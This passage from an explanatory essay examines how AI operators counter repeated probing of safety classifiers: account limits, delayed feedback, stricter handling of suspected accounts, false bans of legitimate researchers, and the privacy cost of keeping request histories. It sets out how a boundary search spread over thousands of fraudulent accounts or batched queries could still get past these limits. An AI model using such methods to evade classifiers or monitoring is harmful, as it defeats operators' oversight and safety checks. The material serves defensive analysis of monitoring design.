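AI companies already respond to repeated requests as well as to single ones. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that, for GPT-5 and later models, an organisation that repeatedly sends requests in a high-risk category receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. An organisation can give each of its users a separate identifier so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access, which the customer can appeal.

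Account limits are less effective against someone who can open many accounts. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of model extraction through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With the earlier limit of ten blocked queries per account, that many accounts would be enough to estimate about ten gradients at d/σ = 1 and n = 10,000, or about a third of one at d/σ = 3. The limit would stop a search that starts far from the boundary, but perhaps not one that starts near it or can use much rougher gradients.

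Operators can also delay or withhold feedback. OpenAI may hold back a response to a user it suspects while it runs more checks, and sends nothing if the checks fail. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't mean the user has broken a rule.

A short delay hardly affects averaging, because the searcher can submit all the copies for one gradient at once and wait only once per step. If a search takes 100 steps, a ten-second delay adds about 17 minutes, while a one-day delay adds more than three months. But no ordinary user would wait a day for an answer, so an operator could impose long delays only on accounts it already suspects.

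The operator can also treat suspected accounts more strictly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, and that monitoring systems consider more context for those accounts. This could disrupt a search that combines results from several accounts, because the same request might succeed on one and fail on another. The model would also refuse some requests from suspected accounts that it would answer for other people.

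### False accusations

Searches are rare, so even an accurate monitor may mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10 accounts in a million are running a search, and a monitor catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 1,010 accounts, and 1,000 of them are innocent.

The mistakes also affect some users much more than others. Suppose the operator closes an account after ten blocks. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, has about a 1 in 10 million chance of losing the account. A researcher who studies dangerous pathogens writes requests much closer to the classifier's boundary. If each of the researcher's 1,000 requests has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of losing the account is more than 99 per cent. The average false-alarm rate can therefore be low even when the rule excludes almost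 everyone in a legitimate profession.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (January edition). Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, or 10.6 per cent of appeals and 0.4 per cent of all bans.

Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users didn't appeal, and those who did were probably more likely than average to be innocent. If 10.6 per cent of all bans were wrong, about 1.2 million people or businesses would have lost accounts unfairly, but the true number is probably lower. The figures also cover much more than searches. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds for a ban, such as creating an account from an unsupported location.

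The operator may mistake an innocent user for an attacker, which is a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Rejecting one query or delaying a response does an innocent user little harm, but blocking them permanently does much more. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

### What the operator has to keep

Stateful monitoring requires the operator to keep information about what people ask. For images, the operator can limit what it keeps. Chen and colleagues stored 256 numbers per image instead of the image itself, partly for privacy, and Blacklight stores codes that are hard to turn back into images. Brown and colleagues' monitor needs more information because it uses a language model to check whether suspicious requests from several users belong together, and the model needs the requests themselves as input.

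Operators can separate this history from people's names. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to convert usernames or email addresses into coded identifiers before sending them. OpenAI then doesn't receive the name or address, but it can still link all of a person's requests, which may themselves reveal who the person is. For customers who arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look suspicious.

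Khilar recommends that a person review the evidence before an operator acts on an alarm. This would prevent some wrongful bans, but the reviewers would have to read private conversations. In the example with a million accounts, 99 per cent of the people whose conversations they read would be innocent.
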